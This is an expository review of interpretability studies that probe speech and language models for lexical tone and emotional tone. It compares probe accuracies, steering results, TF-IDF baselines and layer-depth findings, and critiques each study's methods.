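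Subtracting each vector's centroid leaves (0, 1) or (0, −1), so a second round of clustering can recover the tone. Osakuade and King used 50 clusters in the first round and 450 in the second, which recovered part of the loss. A neural method that also encodes the remainder in several steps did slightly better on Mandarin (0.82) but worse on Yorùbá (0.76).

Averaging the vectors over a vowel before clustering worked badly for Mandarin but made little difference for Yorùbá. This fits the languages' tone systems, because averaging hides the rises and falls in pitch that help distinguish Mandarin tones but keeps the pitch height that distinguishes Yorùbá's level tones.

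An earlier study by the same researchers, *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (Osakuade and King, 2024), shows that the size of the loss depends on the set-up. With 200 clusters at layer 9 of a Mandarin HuBERT model, the tone score fell from 0.79 to 0.49 and the vowel score from 0.99 to 0.86. Both studies nevertheless found a larger loss for tone than for vowels.

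### Can a model learn tones from text alone?

Chinese characters don't mark tone, so a text model can learn it only indirectly, for example from dictionaries or text in pinyin, the standard romanisation. Ji, Hu and Hu tested 17 models for this knowledge in November 2026 (*Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, 2026).

The test divided each syllable into an initial consonant, a final (the rest of the syllable) and a tone. A model had to prefer a true statement that two characters sound exactly alike over a false one, in which the second character differed from the first in one or more of these parts. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

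| What differs | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 32B (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 76.8 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 98.4 |
| Initial and final | 75.9 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Initial only | 67.7 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| Final only | 66.7 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Tone only | 54.7 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 72.7 |

When only the tone differed, the two text-only Qwen models did little better than guessing. When the initial and final already differed, adding a difference in tone changed accuracy by less than one point in all four models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was also trained on audio, did better overall but still poorly on tone.

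Linear probes on the Qwen2.5 models give a different impression. The probes were trained on some of 2,300 characters with a single pronunciation and tested on the rest. They already decoded tone well from the character embeddings and improved only modestly in later layers. They decoded initials and finals less well at first but improved much more with depth.

Selectivity, measured against a control task with shuffled labels, was 0.482 for tone and 0.708 for both initials and finals. Part of this gap comes from the number of classes. With four tones, shuffled labels should give a score of about 0.25, so selectivity can't go much above 0.75. With about 20 initials, it can reach 0.95. Selectivity was therefore around 64% of its maximum for tone and around 75% for initials, a smaller gap than in the raw figures.

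This seems to conflict with the poor result for Chinese BERT as a baseline for speech, but the two results come from different models and different tests. The BERT probe was tested on syllables whose consonants and vowels were absent from the probe's training data. In the Qwen test, a new character could have an exact homophone in the training data, so a vector that identified the whole syllable would be enough to predict the tone. Applying the stricter split to Qwen would show whether its vectors represent tone separately from the rest of the syllable.

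The models do badly on tone even though a probe can read it. The difficulty of comparing two characters rather than classifying one doesn't explain this, since it also applies to initials and finals. Ji and colleagues therefore added directions for each feature to the residual stream. Directions for initials and finals systematically changed the output, while those for tone had much weaker effects. Audio training made tone easier to decode but no easier to steer. At least in the tasks tested, the text models hardly use the tone information that a probe can read.

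### Where emotional tone is most readable

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of emotional events whose writers had picked the emotion they felt from a list of 13. They asked ten language models to name the emotion and trained linear probes to predict it from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B, it levelled off at layer 10 of 16 (63% of the depth).

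They kept only the descriptions that the model had classified correctly. The model's scores are a linear function of the normalised vector at the last layer, so the right answer had to be readable there, and their curves could hardly have fallen much at the end. The curves show at which layer the answer reaches the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the last token's vectors from one prompt to another had no effect in early layers but usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 on, which supports the location shown by the curves.

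Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used about 400,000 short texts based on Reddit comments, with six emotions and a neutral class. They also probed the last token, but with a two-layer MLP, so their results don't establish linear decodability. These are their accuracies:

| Relative depth | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| 25% | 0.736 | 0.636 |
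| 50% | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| 75% | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 100% | 0.767 | 0.788 |

Guessing would score 0.143. The score at the embedding is no higher because attention hasn't yet brought in the rest of the text. Llama scores highest at 50% of its depth, but only half a point above its score at 75%, so it is safer to say that its accuracy levels off by the middle. Qwen scores highest at 75%, and the difference from its score at 50% is much larger. A larger Qwen model labeled the texts and rewrote or generated many of them, which could make them easier for Qwen models to classify.

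Not every model has a middle-layer peak. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions at every layer and checked whether the main direction of variation among these vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. On one set of stories, the correlation in Gemma-4-E4B reached 0.79 at layer 13 of 42 and was near zero by layer 18. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the network and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. Pleasantness could still be readable where the correlation is low, because it could lie along a direction with less variation. A linear probe trained on the ratings would test this more directly.

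### What word counts already reveal

Emotional texts often contain words such as "scared" or "thankful", so a classifier may need only a list of such words. In *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West measured how well such a list works, using 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. At each layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they averaged the token vectors of each text and trained a linear probe on the averages.

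Their baseline, TF-IDF, ignores word order and gives every word in a text a weight. In its basic form, the weight is

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / number of texts that contain the word)

N is the number of training texts, here 3,200. A word in every text gets a weight of zero, since log 1 = 0. A word in 32 texts gets a weight of log 100, about 4.6, for each occurrence. A linear classifier then learns which words go with which emotion.

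| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on averaged embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6 |
| Probe at layer 11 of 28 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe beats guessing by 53.6 points, but word counts alone beat guessing by 44.6 points. Only the remaining 9 points are evidence of anything beyond vocabulary, and with 800 test texts, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The probe on averaged embeddings, which also ignores word order, did no better than TF-IDF, even though embeddings contain what the model has learned about similar words. The extra 9 points therefore probably come from the transformer layers, which can interpret words in context.

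The gain from context depends on which emotions the probe has to tell apart. These are accuracies for pairs, where guessing gives 50%:

| Pair | Probe (%) | Word counts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid, terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Angry, furious | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Devastated, sad | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Lonely, furious | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Furious, grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 |

For "afraid" and "terrified", the model's vectors did no better than word counts, possibly because the texts don't clearly distinguish such similar emotions. One description labelled "angry" is about a football going through a window, and one labelled "furious" is about a dent in a car door. A person would also have to guess which was which, so no method could come close to 100% on all ten emotions.

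Accuracy was similar from layer 8 to layer 17 (about 29 to 61% of the depth). Zhang and Zhong found their highest score at 50% of the depth in a model of the same size and generation, but they used the last token, a nonlinear probe and different texts. The exact layer where a score peaks depends on such choices as well as on the model.

### Does detecting emotion come before naming it?

In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman tried to remove the vocabulary shortcut from the texts themselves. A clinical psychologist, Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that each suggest one of eight emotions without emotion words. One scene evokes grief with a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. Another 96 scenes on the same topics were neutral.

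Linear probes on six Llama and Gemma models classified scenes as emotional or neutral. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random emotional scene above a random neutral one, reached 1.000 or very nearly in all six models, between 9% and 38% of the depth. Probes for the eight emotions peaked later, with best scores between 0.933 and 0.989. These scores were 1.1 to 6.6% lower than on texts with emotion words, and the drop was largest in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models detect emotion early and without keywords, and only later identify the specific emotion.

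Both tasks can clearly be done without explicit emotion words, but the claim about their order is less certain. With two classes instead of eight, the detection task may reach its ceiling earlier even if both kinds of information build up together. Keeman also compares the layer where one score reaches its ceiling with the layer where the other is highest, and a score that keeps rising slightly will always peak late. It would be fairer to train probes on pairs such as grief and rage, with as many examples as for emotional and neutral scenes, and compare the depths at which these and the detection probes reach the same score.

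The scenes also contain words that suggest an emotion without naming it. "Urn", for example, suggests grief, but the fixed lists of emotional terms that Keeman checked the scenes against would miss it. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the scenes would learn such words if they recurred, and would show how much of the perfect detection score they explain. Keeman did rule out rich detail as a shortcut, since the probe gave 24 equally detailed neutral scenes an average probability of only 0.04 of being emotional.

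Keeman's other evidence for two separate processes comes from copying vectors between prompts. Copying succeeded 100% of the time when the vectors came from a text about a different emotion, compared with 75 to 87.5% when the emotion was the same. Keeman infers that the vectors carry a general signal that a text is emotional. But Keeman defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text, so the result would mean that the vectors carry a specific emotion. The comparison also uses only 17 and 8 pairs of texts, too few to settle the question.

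### Why the depths can't be compared

Lexical tone is easiest to read linearly at layer 8 of 12 (67% of the depth) in the Mandarin speech model, and the linear readability of emotional tone levels off at 63% of the depth in Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity of these figures means very little, because the same relative depth corresponds to different stages of processing in the two kinds of model.

Layer 0 of a text model is only the embedding, while layer 0 of wav2vec 2.0 is the output of a seven-layer convolutional network applied to the sound. Counting those seven layers would put the tone peak at layer 15 of 19, or 79%. A text token can also be a whole word, while a speech model may need to combine ten vectors to represent one syllable. The speech model's attention can use later sounds to do this, whereas a text decoder can use only earlier tokens.

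The final layers also serve different tasks, since a text decoder has to predict the next token and the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 has to identify hidden sounds. De la Fuente and Jurafsky note that the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 become more like the original acoustic features again. In a version with the same architecture but fine-tuned for transcription, they found the tone peak at 83% of the depth rather than 67%.

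Measuring both features in one model avoids most of these problems. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) did this in three models that process both audio and text. Before fine-tuning, probes for the emotion in the speaker's voice became less accurate in deeper layers, while probes for the sentiment of the words became more accurate. Both kinds of probe read the same layers in each model, so the way depth was counted can't explain the difference.
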